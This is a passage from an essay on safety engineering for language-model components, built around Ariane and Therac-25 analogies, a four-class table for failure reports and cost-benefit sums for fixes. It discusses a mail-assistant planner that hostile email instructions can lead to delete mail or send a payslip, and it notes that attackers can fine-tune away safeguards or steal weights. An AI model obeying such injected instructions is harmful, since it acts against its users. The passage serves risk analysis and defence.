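A company that sells a language model faces the Ariane problem with every customer, because each one builds a different system around the model. An output filter masks the planner's attempt to email a payslip, but the same attempt is a true alarm in a product without a filter. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that may help with creative writing in one product and summarise patients' medical records in another, where a mistake could do much more harm.

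The supplier often can't tell which failures its customers' systems will expose. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with safety work on general-purpose models, which typically looks at dangers beyond any particular application. The supplier's *D* would have to include any input that any customer's product might pass to the model.

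Attackers can redesign a failed attack, as researchers did with the stop signs, or remove the safeguards that stopped it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how someone might fine-tune a model on harmful data to weaken its safeguards, or steal its weights and run it without external safeguards. If a failure is harmless only because of a filter on the supplier's servers, it stops being harmless when the model runs elsewhere.

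One alternative to fixing the model is to test every deployment separately. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of interacting agents, proposes repeating the tests for each deployment and again after any change to its model, prompt, resources or rules. This would have caught the Ariane fault, but every customer would have to pay to look for the same failures, so fixing the model once may be cheaper.

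A fix in the model, however, affects every customer, including those who rely on the behaviour it removes. If the supplier trains the planner to ignore all instructions in emails, the planner will be useless in a product meant to carry out emailed requests from colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that fixes can introduce new risks, so the supplier would have to test the retrained model.

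### How to classify the reports

A company shouldn't file every failure that doesn't lift under "false alarm". Four classes are enough to keep the important differences:

| Class | Evidence | What to record | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A deployed input makes the whole system fail | The input and the harm | Fix it, or have a named person accept the risk |
| Masked | The component fails in the running system, but something downstream prevents harm in every case tested | What prevents the harm | Count how often it does so, and retest if it changes |
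| Not reproduced | No lift has worked, and nobody has shown that none can | The inputs tried, the number of runs and what reached the component | Keep the report open |
| Proved unreachable | The upstream code rules out the failing input for every system input in *D* | The proof, its assumptions and the choice of *D* | Retest if any of these change |

The Tyler engineers had not reproduced the failure, and they treated it as impossible. Under this scheme, the report would have stayed open, but the hospital would still have had to decide whether to use the machine in the meantime. A day of failed attempts to reproduce the failure is poor evidence that a machine is safe when it may have just given someone a massive overdose.

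"Masked" here applies only to the cases tested, and a proof that a failure is unreachable holds only for the system as it was at the time. The Ariane Board wanted suppliers of critical equipment to provide a "declaration of limitation" stating such restrictions. For the mail assistant, this could be a note beside the search tool's 2,000-character limit, saying that the planner follows hostile instructions at the end of much longer messages. An automatic check that blocks any increase in the limit until someone repeats the test would be better, because people don't always read notes.

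### When a fix is worth its cost

For failures that aren't confirmed, the company can compare the cost of a fix with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *q* be the probability that the failure will cause harm over some period if nobody fixes it. This includes the chance that it is already reachable and the chance that a later change exposes it without anyone noticing in time. Let *L* be the cost of that harm, *e* the share of the risk that the fix would remove, and *c* the full cost of the fix, including any damage to the component's other abilities. The fix is worth making if

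*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The planner deletes a user's mail if it reads a hostile instruction at the end of a 30,000-character message, and the 2,000-character limit makes this unreachable. There is a 20% chance that someone will raise the limit in the next two years, and a 25% chance that the team will then overlook the failure, so *q* is 5%. The harm would cost $400,000. Retraining would remove 60% of the risk and cost $30,000. The expected saving is

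0.6 × 0.05 × $400,000 = $12,000,

so retraining isn't worth it. Suppose an automatic check on the limit costs $500 and reduces the chance of overlooking the failure from 25% to 5%. It lowers *q* to 1% and saves an expected $16,000, which makes it a much better choice.

A supplier that sells the planner for use in 30 such products should decide differently. If the same numbers apply to each product, retraining still costs $30,000 but saves an expected $360,000 in total. Retraining would be worthwhile with only three products.

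These sums are only as reliable as the probabilities in them, and Leveson argues that nobody can assess the probability that a particular software flaw will cause a serious loss. Anyone who knew enough about the flaw to assess that, she writes, could fix it instead. AECL's calculations support her distrust. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company assigned a generic failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour to software events. In September 1985, it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that modifications had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. The hospital's physicist later cited this claim as a reason staff hadn't suspected an overdose when a patient developed burns that winter.

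Leveson proposes designing for the worst case instead. She points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases its decisions on verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years, it lost none covered by the programme. The record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from excluding probabilities.

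Her argument that people could fix a flaw they understood is weaker for language models, because developers may know exactly which message misleads a planner and still be unable to train the weakness away. They have to choose which failures to work on, which is hard to do without some estimate of risk, but the estimate doesn't need to be precise. In the example, retraining is worthwhile if *q* is above 12.5%, so the company only has to judge whether *q* is above or below that figure. If 20 lifts had instead failed to reproduce the failure, the earlier calculation would leave a 26% chance that it is already reachable. Assuming an attacker would find it, that is enough to justify retraining, or at least more attempts to reproduce it.

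When a failure could kill someone, Leveson's approach is safer, and engineers should assume that the failure will reach the running system, which amounts to setting *q* to 1. They may still decide not to retrain the component if they can limit the harm another way. In the mail assistant, a confirmation step for deletions would limit the harm even from planner failures that no tester has found.
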